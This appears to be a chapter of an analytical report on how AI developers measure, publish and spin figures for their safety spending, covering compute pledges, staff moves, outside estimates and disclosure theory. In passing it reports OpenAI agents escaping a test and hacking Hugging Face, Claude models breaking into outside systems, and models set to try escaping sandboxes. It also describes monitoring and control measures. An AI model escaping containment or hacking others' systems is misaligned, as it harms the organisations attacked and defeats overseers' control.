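If the 1 to 2% is a share of the July 2023 compute, it also matches the delayed schedule that Kahn's source described, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. This defence is less convincing because OpenAI had not announced such a schedule and the team did not last until the fourth year.

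When a team's chips are older than the rest of the company's, its share of the chips can overstate its share of the computing power. If a team gets 2% of a company's chips, and each does a third as much work as each of the company's other chips, the team has about 0.7% of the computing power. Reporting in H100-equivalents, the common unit that Dean and Larsen suggest, would correct for this if the company converts each type of chip at a realistic rate.

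Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers on existential safety, meaning preventing catastrophes that could end humanity, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One spokesperson's remark is weak evidence about a research programme. Altman's comments are better evidence of how OpenAI treats commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told the New Yorker his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety. On his shifting commitments, he said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that his field changes extremely quickly.

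That is a fair reason to revise a research plan, and also for outsiders to put little weight on a four-year promise with no schedule or published amount, especially as companies in other industries have also announced more than they later spent. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI may still meet the weaker versions of its pledge.

### OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10%

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring increased compute use by about 20%. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. An overhead is normally measured against the work it is added to, so a job that takes 100 units of compute would need 20 more for monitoring, which is about 17% of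 the combined 120. Monitoring's share of the whole company's compute depends on how much of the company's work the monitors cover.

The next figure came from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, in an interview with MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises him as saying that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its computing power from training to safety work, including monitoring. He also said that OpenAI now monitors all training runs as well as its released models.

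This statement gives the size of a change but not the starting level. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute, moving 5 to 10 of them to safety would double or triple a safety budget of 5 units, but would raise a budget of 20 by only a quarter to a half. It is also unclear which total the percentages refer to. Taken literally, they refer to all of OpenAI's compute. If Chen meant 5 to 10% of the compute used for training, and training uses half of all compute, the shift is only 2.5 to 5% of the total.

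The summary also did not give a duration, which matters because OpenAI had announced only days earlier that it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI gives up little by lending safety researchers chips that would otherwise sit idle during the pause, and it may want them back when training resumes. Chen also said that the company would not take itself far off the frontier of AI development, so it has a strong reason to move the chips back to training if rivals start to pull ahead.

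At the August figure of 20% overhead, the 5 to 10 units shifted would be enough to monitor 25 to 50 units of other work. If OpenAI does monitor every training run, this alone could use up most of the shift and leave little for research. Other precautions also need chips. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests AI. It also monitors frontier models in most of their internal and external uses. Anthropic left the compute for its safety classifiers out of its 6%, so the two companies' figures would not be comparable even if OpenAI had given a total and a starting level.

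The shift may be very large compared with the 2023 pledge. By September 2026, the invented fleet from the table is in its fourth year and supplies 2,700 units a year. A 5% shift would be 135 units a year, enough to fulfill the entire 20-unit version of the pledge in about eight weeks. Whether it would count depends on whether monitoring is work on superintelligence alignment, as the 2023 post required, or only on AI safety, as OpenAI told the senators.

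A headline could make OpenAI's effort look more than twice as big by giving the share of staff instead of the share of compute. news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* relays a newspaper report that the company took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. A quarter of the engineers and 5 to 10% of the compute could easily describe the same effort, since fixing security faults needs many people and few chips.

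### Anthropic's hundred employees

Anthropic gave a count of people instead of a percentage. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and announcing changes at the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had earlier moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams that train its models or run them for users. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

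A headcount is easier to picture than a share of chips, and it doesn't shrink when the company buys more chips. But Mathur's report doesn't include how many staff Anthropic had or how many already worked on safety. The invented company from the first chapter has 1,000 researchers, 150 of them on safety, so moving 100 more to safety would raise the safety share from 15% to 25%. In a company with 3,000 researchers and 600 on safety, the same move would raise it from 20% to about 23%.

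The 100 people also do several kinds of work, including security, which is only partly safety work. If 80 of them worked on security and 20 on alignment, the announcement would be accurate, but a reader interested mainly in alignment who counted all 100 would overestimate the change by a factor of five.

It also isn't clear how long the employees will stay. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, so some of the staff who would have worked on it presumably had time to spare. They may go back when training starts. But moving senior leaders for just a few weeks is disruptive, so their inclusion suggests that Anthropic expects the new work to last.

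The delay has clearer terms than the staff move, with a start, a planned end and a minimum of six weeks. According to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. But how much progress a delay gives up also depends on how fast the models are improving. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

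### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers want every developer to spend at least a fixed share on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Chinese and Western scientists had asked developers for the same minimum in an October 2023 statement from their meeting series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

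A minimum share of each year's budget grows with the company, so it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge. In the invented fleet, a third of each year's compute adds up to 1,333 units over four years, compared with 20 or 80 units for a fifth of the first fleet.

Competition is the better argument for a quota. A developer that moves chips from training to safety may fall behind rivals that don't, and Chen's remark about staying near the frontier shows how seriously companies take this risk. According to Mathur, Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, since a single company that ignores safety standards could endanger the public even if most competitors followed them. He was arguing for mandatory safeguards rather than a quota, but a binding minimum would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending more on safety, because it would apply to every developer. A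 regulator can also count money or chips long before anyone can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

Spending a third on safety would be a very big change from current practice, if Anthropic's 6% of research compute is typical, and it would change how safety research is done. The invented company spends $5.6 billion a year on research compute and research staff, including $390 million, or 7%, on safety. Reaching a third would take almost $1.5 billion more. At the company's average salary cost of $600,000, that would pay for nearly 2,500 researchers on top of the 1,000 it has now. If the company spent the money on compute instead, each of its 150 safety researchers would have about $12 million of compute a year, more than twice as much as capability researchers use now.

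That objection might have been decisive in 2024, because few safety teams could have used so many chips well. It is weaker now that AI agents can run experiments by themselves and turn compute into research with fewer people. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on the same idea. But agents can also run thousands of pointless experiments, and a company that has to fill a quota by December would have little reason to stop them.

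A quota also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. In a company with a lot of mixed-purpose work, the rule for counting that work can change the safety share from 6% to 36%, which is enough to clear the one-third minimum without any change in how the company uses its chips. The phrase "safety and ethical use" gives companies even more latitude, since it could cover much of content moderation. A company could also shrink the denominator, for example by booking the cost of training data under product development instead of R&D. Companies have similar incentives when they report voluntary figures, but far more money is at stake under a legal minimum.

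The more serious objection is that a fixed share ignores need. A third of the research budget is more than a developer of small menu-translation models needs to spend on safety, but it may be far too little for a company close to building something it can't control. In Li Gan's model, most of the useful shift toward safety research comes early, so a company that spent a constant share would spend too little at the beginning and perhaps too much at the end. Companies might also treat the minimum as sufficient.

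Westover and Sheffield want to define limits on capability compute. Such limits are related to a quota but not equivalent to one, because they slow capability without guaranteeing any safety research. A company that capped capability work at two-thirds of its compute could use the entire remaining third to serve customers.

WSOC-TV reports that Amodei's November proposals would instead block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved correspondingly. A company that found a cheap and effective safeguard could then proceed without spending a third of its budget on safety, while one that spent half without success would have to wait. Relabelling a project as safety work would not help a company meet this requirement. But somebody has to judge whether safety has improved enough, and the tests for this are much less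 reliable than a count of chips. A modest minimum share could be useful while those tests remain poor, as long as regulators define the numerator and denominator themselves and don't accept the spending as proof that a model is safe to release.

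## What outsiders infer when companies publish no figure

AI developers usually don't publish how much they spend on safety, so outsiders have tried to estimate it from staff profiles, research papers and job adverts. Their estimates differ widely.

### Counting staff from public profiles

For a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading developers for figures on their safety staff. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Olson, 2026). The four companies employ an estimated 11,000 people or more, so these staff make up at most about 3.4% of the total.

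According to the full column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. That work included aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also counted some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

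The method can easily miss people without a profile and engineers whose profile gives only a generic title. It can also overcount, because people who take part in bug bounties often work elsewhere and so may be included in the 373 but not in the 11,000.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll. In the invented company from the first chapter, 150 of 1,000 research staff work on safety, or 15%. If the company employs another 2,000 people outside research, those 150 are 5% of its workforce. Olson also compares investment in safety roles with spending on making the systems more powerful, which a headcount can't measure. Counting research staff may make companies look better than comparing spending would, since safety has 15% of the invented company's research staff but gets only 7% of its spending on research staff and research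 compute.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered another number. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". It also said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

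Anthropic's objection is plausible, since a count by team or job title misses safety work done elsewhere. But a company can count the people whose day job is safety, and if it knows 119 is much too low, it must have some idea of the right number, so Anthropic could at least have given a range.

Without knowing the starting headcount, readers also can't judge the relative size of Anthropic's later move of more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Adding 100 people would increase a staff of 119 by 84%, but a staff of 400 by only 25%.

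A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical safety research at 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of 604 across the whole field. The count is meant to include only teams that work full time on technical safety, and is based partly on their research agendas and publications. Glass.ai found 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined, more than five times the paper's total of 45 for the first two. The difference in definition probably explains much of the gap, but 15 looks too low for OpenAI under almost any definition, since its Superalignment team alone had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in 2024.

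Job adverts are easier to count, but they measure hiring plans rather than staff. Epoch AI analysed open roles at leading developers and found that, within a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's adverts and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Growth in sales hiring can lower the safety share of adverts even if a company hires as many safety researchers as before. A safety team will also advertise more if people keep leaving.

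Even an exact headcount would be a weak guide to results. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She uses the example to argue that technology companies get a lot of publicity for humanitarian projects that few of their staff work on, but it also shows that a small team can produce some of a company's most important research.

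### Counting publications

Publications are easier to find than staff, and they carry dates, so outsiders can follow them over time. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google model, estimated from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. The paper then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed.

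The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023. However, the samples are small, and the companies' confidence ranges overlap or nearly do. The model also classified posts by title alone, and the rounding discards information. For example, ten posts that each have a 40% chance of being about safety would count as zero safety posts, although the best estimate is four.

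The apparent decline at Anthropic may instead reflect a change in where the company publishes. The analysis covered its main research page but not its alignment blog, where it publishes many of its safety studies. If more of this work moved to the blog over time, the safety share on the main page would fall even if Anthropic did as much safety research as before.

A count of safety publications alone gives a different picture. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index includes a count of publications that could help prevent large-scale harm from AI.

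| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Anthropic's output of safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell. But safety work's share of all publications fell at Anthropic and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Both measures could be accurate, because a company can publish more safety work each year while its other publications grow even faster. Readers who judged the companies' priorities by output would reach nearly the opposite conclusion from those who judged by share.

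Neither measure gives the share of spending, mainly because companies choose what to publish. A method that makes models stronger is valuable to competitors, so a developer has good reason to keep it secret. Most safety research gives competitors less of an advantage, and publishing it improves the company's reputation. Suppose the invented company finishes 100 research projects a year, 15 of them on safety, and publishes 12 safety projects and 8 others. Safety makes up 60% of its publications, compared with 15% of its research staff and 6% of its research compute. If it publishes 12 safety projects and 28 others the next year, the safety share of its publications halves to 30% without any change in the research.

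Google DeepMind publishes a lot of applied work, including in science, which lowers the safety share of its publications. That lower share doesn't show that it devotes less of its language model work to safety than its rivals do. Companies also withhold some safety research for good reasons, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it.

Publications also differ enormously in cost, but a publication count gives a short paper by two people the same weight as a year-long project that used thousands of chips. It leaves out safety spending that produces no papers, such as spending on the chips that OpenAI uses to monitor its training runs.

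Counts of papers can be more useful for finding neglected topics. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. It did not count the companies' other papers, so its results don't show what share were about safety. It looked for approaches that had few or no papers and that companies were also unlikely to pursue later, given the effects on their reputation, their regulatory burden and the usefulness of their products.

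The think tank named three such approaches: safety by design, safety among multiple interacting AI systems, and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Such a list is useful to donors, but it goes out of date quickly. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mentoring outside researchers on model organisms. A donor who still relied on the 2024 list might pay for work that companies now support.

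### The Future of Life Institute's index

The title analysis describes the index as a much better version of the same exercise, but the two measure different things. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

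None of the 37 indicators measures how much money, computing power or staff time a company gives to safety. The closest are the publication tally and an indicator on support for outside research, under which the institute lists OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. That commitment is a safety expense, but it is about 0.15% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and it excludes what OpenAI spends on its own safety work. A developer could improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy at almost no cost, while doubling its internal safety budget might not change the grade at all.

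In a survey sent in April 2026, the institute asked the companies to describe their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each. It did not ask for a safety budget or the share of compute used for safety. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Z.ai gave the only number in the printed answers to this question, reporting "10+" people in a centre for immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, while Anthropic and Meta listed teams.

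The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It says it can't assess how much companies invest in the cybersecurity that protects trained models, because they rarely disclose this. Experts grading DeepSeek's preparation for extreme risks, for example, had almost no public evidence of a strategy and gave the company an F. That may be the right grade for a company that discloses so little, but it doesn't establish how much DeepSeek does in private.

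Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, because their business customers can add their own safety controls. If so, some of the safety spending on Mistral's models would be in its customers' budgets. The institute would not see that spending, and a count of Mistral's staff would not reflect it.

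### The unravelling argument

Olson also treated the companies' silence as evidence, writing that having to rely on LinkedIn and the web instead of company figures suggested that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a formal version of this reasoning in 1981, which economists now call the unravelling argument.

Suppose five companies give 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their research compute to safety. Each knows its own share and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie. Readers think better of a company with a higher share. They know the five values but not which company has which, so they assume that any company that hasn't published its share has the average share of all those that haven't.

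| Companies still silent | Share readers assume for each | Company that gains most by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% | 5% | 8% |
| 2%, 4%, 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 2%, 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | 2% | none |

At first readers assume 6% for every company, which understates the share of the company at 10%, so it publishes. That lowers the average for the other four to 5%, so the company at 8% does better by publishing too. This continues until only the company at 2% is silent, and readers can work out its share anyway. The companies needn't publish one after another, because each can foresee the result. If the assumptions hold, readers should treat silence as proof of the lowest possible figure.

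### Where the argument fails for AI developers

If the argument were right, at most one of the four companies Olson wrote about would have stayed silent, unless several were tied for the lowest figure. None gave a number, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong.

Readers have no reliable way to verify a safety figure. A company that gives 4% of its research compute to safety could report 10% by counting mixed-purpose work generously, without lying outright. Readers who know this will discount every figure, including honest ones, so a company that really gives 10% has less to gain by publishing. Independent audits of the kind Lifland proposes would restore some of the benefit of publishing an honest figure.

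Publishing also has drawbacks. Sorting thousands of computing jobs takes work, and the result may tell competitors how a company uses its chips. Critics can also measure the company against a published number later, as OpenAI learned from its 20% pledge. Suppose these drawbacks are as bad for each of the five companies as appearing to have a safety share 2.5 percentage points lower. The companies at 8% and 10% still publish. The company at 6% stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 3.5%, while readers would credit it with 4% if it stayed silent, the average for it and the two companies below it. Readers who understand these drawbacks should therefore assume about 4% for a silent company, twice the lowest figure.

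A company may also publish no figure because it has none. Nobody there knows what share of compute goes to safety until somebody classifies its research jobs as safety or other work. In that case the company isn't concealing anything, although the lack of a figure does suggest that managers have not needed one to run the company.

This excuse is much weaker for staff numbers. A company could count its safety teams from the payroll and publish the total with a note that other employees contribute too. Not publishing headcount is therefore better evidence of an unimpressive number than not publishing compute is. It is still not strong evidence, because companies may fear that readers would ignore the note.

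Not all readers think better of a company that devotes a high share of its spending to safety. Some investors may dislike the cost, and some members of the public may wonder what the company has built that needs so much safety work. So a developer may choose not to publish its figure even if it is high.

Z.ai reported a team of just over ten people in the survey, while much larger developers gave no number. This also doesn't fit the simple argument that the companies with the most to show will publish first. Z.ai may have been less worried about how readers would react, or it may simply have filled in the form. Either way, a company's willingness to answer was a poor guide to the size of its team.

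### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion when a company publishes no figure. If they keep assuming 6% for every such company, the companies at 2% and 4% are better off not publishing, and the one at 6% has no reason to publish.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple two-player game to test how people interpret silence. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so silence usually meant bad news. But many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

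The researchers also asked the players what they believed. Receivers' actions were strongly related to their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged what silence meant rather than ignored a correct judgement. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were correct on average, so silence was a sensible choice for a sender with bad news.

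The result probably applies to most readers of AI news, who are in a worse position than the receivers. A receiver at least knew that the sender had information and had chosen to withhold it, while someone reading about a new model may never notice that the article lacks a safety budget. Readers also rarely get feedback, because withheld figures seldom come out later. Those who assumed in 2023 that OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting its 20% waited almost a year before Fortune's anonymous sources told them otherwise. Professional investors and regulators may do better, since they compare many companies and can ask follow-up questions, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about them.

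An article about voluntary disclosure on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. The Future of Life Institute does something similar by printing its questions beside the companies' answers and naming the companies that did not reply. In the question on safety staff, for example, readers can see that the institute asked OpenAI for a number and received a list of teams.

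## How companies select and present spending figures

A company's reasons for publishing a safety figure affect what readers should infer from it. Accounting researchers have two main explanations for why companies disclose such information. According to signalling theory, companies that perform well disclose more because the facts favour them, as in the unravelling argument. According to legitimacy theory, companies need society's acceptance to survive, so those whose conduct has put that acceptance in doubt disclose more. A developer that volunteers its safety budget may therefore be doing better than its rivals, or it may be responding to doubts about its conduct.

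### Do good or bad performers disclose more?

Researchers have mostly tested the two theories on pollution, because factories in many US industries have to report their toxic chemical releases to the government's public Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can compare this record with what the companies write about themselves.

*Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) compared the two at 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries. It scored each firm's voluntary disclosures with a detailed index, and measured performance by how much of its toxic waste the firm recycled and how much it released per dollar of sales. Firms with better records disclosed more, which supports signalling theory. Most of the index's points were for "hard" disclosures, such as emissions data, which a heavy polluter can't easily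 imitate.

The same study found patterns that only legitimacy theory could explain. According to the Rotman School of Management's press release about the research, *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, companies shamed into disclosure by bad press tend to make more "soft" claims, which are hard to verify, and may not improve afterwards. The study provides little evidence about spending, because spending figures, including fines, could earn a firm at most 3 of the index's 95 points.

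In *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012) examined why some Fortune 500 companies in industries that report to the inventory disclosed how much they had invested in pollution control. US rules require companies to disclose only material amounts, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. The overwhelming majority of the disclosed amounts weren't material, so the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Cho and colleagues infer that the companies that disclosed nothing probably had no material amounts to report either.

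Companies that published the figures did not go on to do better environmentally than the others, as they should have if the figures signaled serious commitment. After controlling for size and industry, Cho and colleagues found that disclosing companies tended to have worse environmental records. The researchers concluded that companies use such figures strategically when they face political and regulatory pressure.

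Silva‐Gao (2012), in *The Disclosure of Environmental Capital Expenditures*, found the opposite among US electric utilities. Utilities with lower greenhouse gas emission rates were more likely to report environmental capital spending, invested more overall, and had better financial results. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a utility can have low carbon emissions and still release a lot of toxic waste. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review, notes that studies in this field contradict one another, supposedly because they measure performance inconsistently.

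Cho and colleagues' study is probably the closer parallel to AI, since it covers several industries and concerns amounts that few investors needed to know. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) gives a reason to expect such behaviour. Markets don't always reward good environmental conduct or punish bad conduct, so a poor performer deciding what to disclose may consider more than whether a fact is flattering. Publishing a spending figure that is too small to affect profits carries little risk for a company.

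The AI cases fit both theories. Anthropic published its 6% figure seven weeks after reporting that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's research chief gave his figure of 5 to 10% after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. Legitimacy theory predicts this timing. But Anthropic had also just come first in the Future of Life Institute's index, which fits signalling theory. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so nobody can run the same tests on developers.

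### Choosing what to measure

*Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* (Merkl-Davies and Brennan, 2007) reviews research on how managers write the unaudited parts of company reports. It sorts techniques of impression management into seven types. Impression management means presenting information so that readers think better of a company than the full record warrants. One type is making bad news hard to read, though the evidence that companies do this is mixed. A study of 55,719 annual filings by US companies found that those with lower earnings wrote less readable reports, but several smaller studies found no link. Other techniques, such as choosing which number to publish, apply more directly to spending figures.

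One example of a misleading report is Enron's letter to shareholders for 2000, the year before the energy company collapsed. The letter announced record net income of $1.3 billion, which left out charges that Enron classed as one-off. With those charges included, net income in Enron's own accounts was $979 million. Both figures were in the annual report, but the letter appeared before the accounts.

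According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026), Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good". The new fund accounts for only 5% of its shares. The rest comes from the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and from a scheme in which Anthropic matches shares that employees donate. The 20% is a fair measure of how much of the company will go to good causes, but only the 5% is a new commitment by Anthropic itself. Neither figure measures safety spending, since Anthropic mentions donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to people as possible uses.

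A company can also change a measure while keeping its name. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reworded its threshold for models that could help create novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be the better test, but anyone who sees "threshold not met" in two successive years will assume that Anthropic applied the same test both times. Redefining safety work between two budgets would mislead readers in the same way.

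### Choosing the comparison

The choice of periods to compare can make the same growth look larger. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, a factor of 5.2. The revenue and compute totals in the same article show a rise from $0.50 in the first half of 2025 to $1.82 in the first half of 2026, a factor of 3.7. Both comparisons are accurate. The first factor is larger because it covers fifteen months of growth instead of twelve. Converted to a yearly rate, it is also about 3.7.

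Companies also choose whom to compare themselves with. In October 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. He said this was more than any other technology company spent, even adjusted for scale. Investors could not check this because rivals published few comparable totals.

### Meta's running total

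Facebook, now Meta, has presented its safety spending as a cumulative total since 2016. In September 2021, while the Wall Street Journal was publishing articles based on leaked company documents, Facebook wrote that it had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security over that period and had 40,000 people working on them. By early 2024, the reported total was more than $20 billion.

| Meta's safety and security figures | 2021 | 2023 |
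|---|---|---|
| Total since 2016, as announced | over $13bn (September 2021) | over $20bn (early 2024) |
| Spending in the year | over $5bn | around $5bn |
| People | 40,000 | around 40,000 |
| Company revenue | $117.9bn | $134.9bn |
| Year's spending as a share of revenue | about 4.2% | about 3.7% |

The running total grew by more than half, although yearly spending and the number of people hardly changed and spending fell as a share of revenue. A running total rises whenever any money is spent, so Meta could have cut its safety spending to $1 billion a year and still announced a higher total every January.

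It is also unclear what the total included. Facebook said the money went to "teams and technology". About 15,000 of the 40,000 people were content reviewers, many of them contractors, so the 40,000 were not all engineers or researchers. "Safety and security" covered work as different as removing violent posts and stopping hackers.

The documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, showed how unevenly the company divided one part of this effort. According to the Wall Street Journal, Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and dealing with false or misleading information. Only 13% of those hours went to content from outside the United States. The New York Times reported the same 87–13 split for the budget for this work, and noted that North Americans were only 10% of the platform's daily users. By these figures, Facebook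 devoted about sixty times as much of this work to the average North American user as to the average user elsewhere.

Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. The objection is reasonable, and including the partners would narrow the gap. But Facebook didn't publish the corrected split, so readers couldn't tell by how much.

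Haugen made a slightly different claim to US senators, that 87% of the spending on misinformation went to English, although only about 9% of users spoke it. A split by language could look quite different from a split by country, because Facebook users in India and Nigeria post a great deal in English. Facebook said that its reviewers worked in more than 70 languages, but this figure counts every language with at least some coverage, so almost all the effort could still go to one of them.

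The 87% may not hold for Facebook's whole safety budget. At 2,000 hours a year, 3.2 million hours is the work of about 1,600 people, or 4% of the 40,000 that Facebook announced the following year. The documents show that a large total can hide a very uneven split, but not how Facebook divided the work of the other 96%. A similar question for AI developers might be how much of their testing covers attacks in languages other than English.

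### Emphasis, credit and blame

Companies can also shape impressions through the order and wording of what they report. Anthropic organises its *Public Benefit Report* around five "pillars", the first of which is headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Anthropic makes clear on its website that this is a goal, but the heading is in the present tense, so on its own it reads as an achievement. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, a column for a trade magazine, calls it "a particularly bold objective" and quotes Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, who wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

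Attribution means assigning credit or blame. Merkl-Davies and Brennan report that managers commonly credit good results to their own decisions and blame bad ones on outside events. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about Anthropic's letter to Congress on the incidents in which Claude models hacked outside systems. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence that the models had misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet, but not everything they did after reaching it.

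Companies like to present a year without incidents as proof that their safety budget works, so it matters what they credit or blame for each year's results. If a developer credits its budget for a year without incidents but blames a contractor for a year with several, no result could count against the budget, and readers should not treat the year without incidents as evidence for it.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

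Anthropic was largely free to choose what to put in its *Public Benefit Report*. Willison (2026) points out that a public benefit corporation doesn't have to file the annual public documents that US tax authorities require from nonprofits. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "concrete proof of our progress" and says the company owes the public an honest accounting. She gives several examples of what people have done with Claude.

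| Example in the foreword | Output | Outcome it might lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day | Faster reports | Fewer infections |
| Dashboards built from clinic registers in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Earlier warning | More patients treated in time |
| Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a target | Candidate molecules | A medicine that works |

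All three are outputs. Amodei is fairly careful about this. She calls the binders an early step in drug design and says only that the clinics can now plan for future surges. The same dashboards recorded over 6,000 women at prenatal visits but only 1,762 births attended by a health worker. The software revealed this gap quickly, but people still have to explain it and act on it. The clinic team is investigating, and part of the gap may be women who had not yet given birth.

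The few outcomes in the foreword are benefits to individual users, such as a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother because Claude took over some tasks. Anthropic had answers from 81,000 users to choose from, so readers can learn little about the other users from a few positive answers.

None of these examples includes a cost figure, so readers can't compare the benefits with the spending behind them. The examples also describe benefits of using Claude, as the one about the 33,000 security flaws does, so readers could easily come away with a good impression of Anthropic's safety work without learning anything about it.

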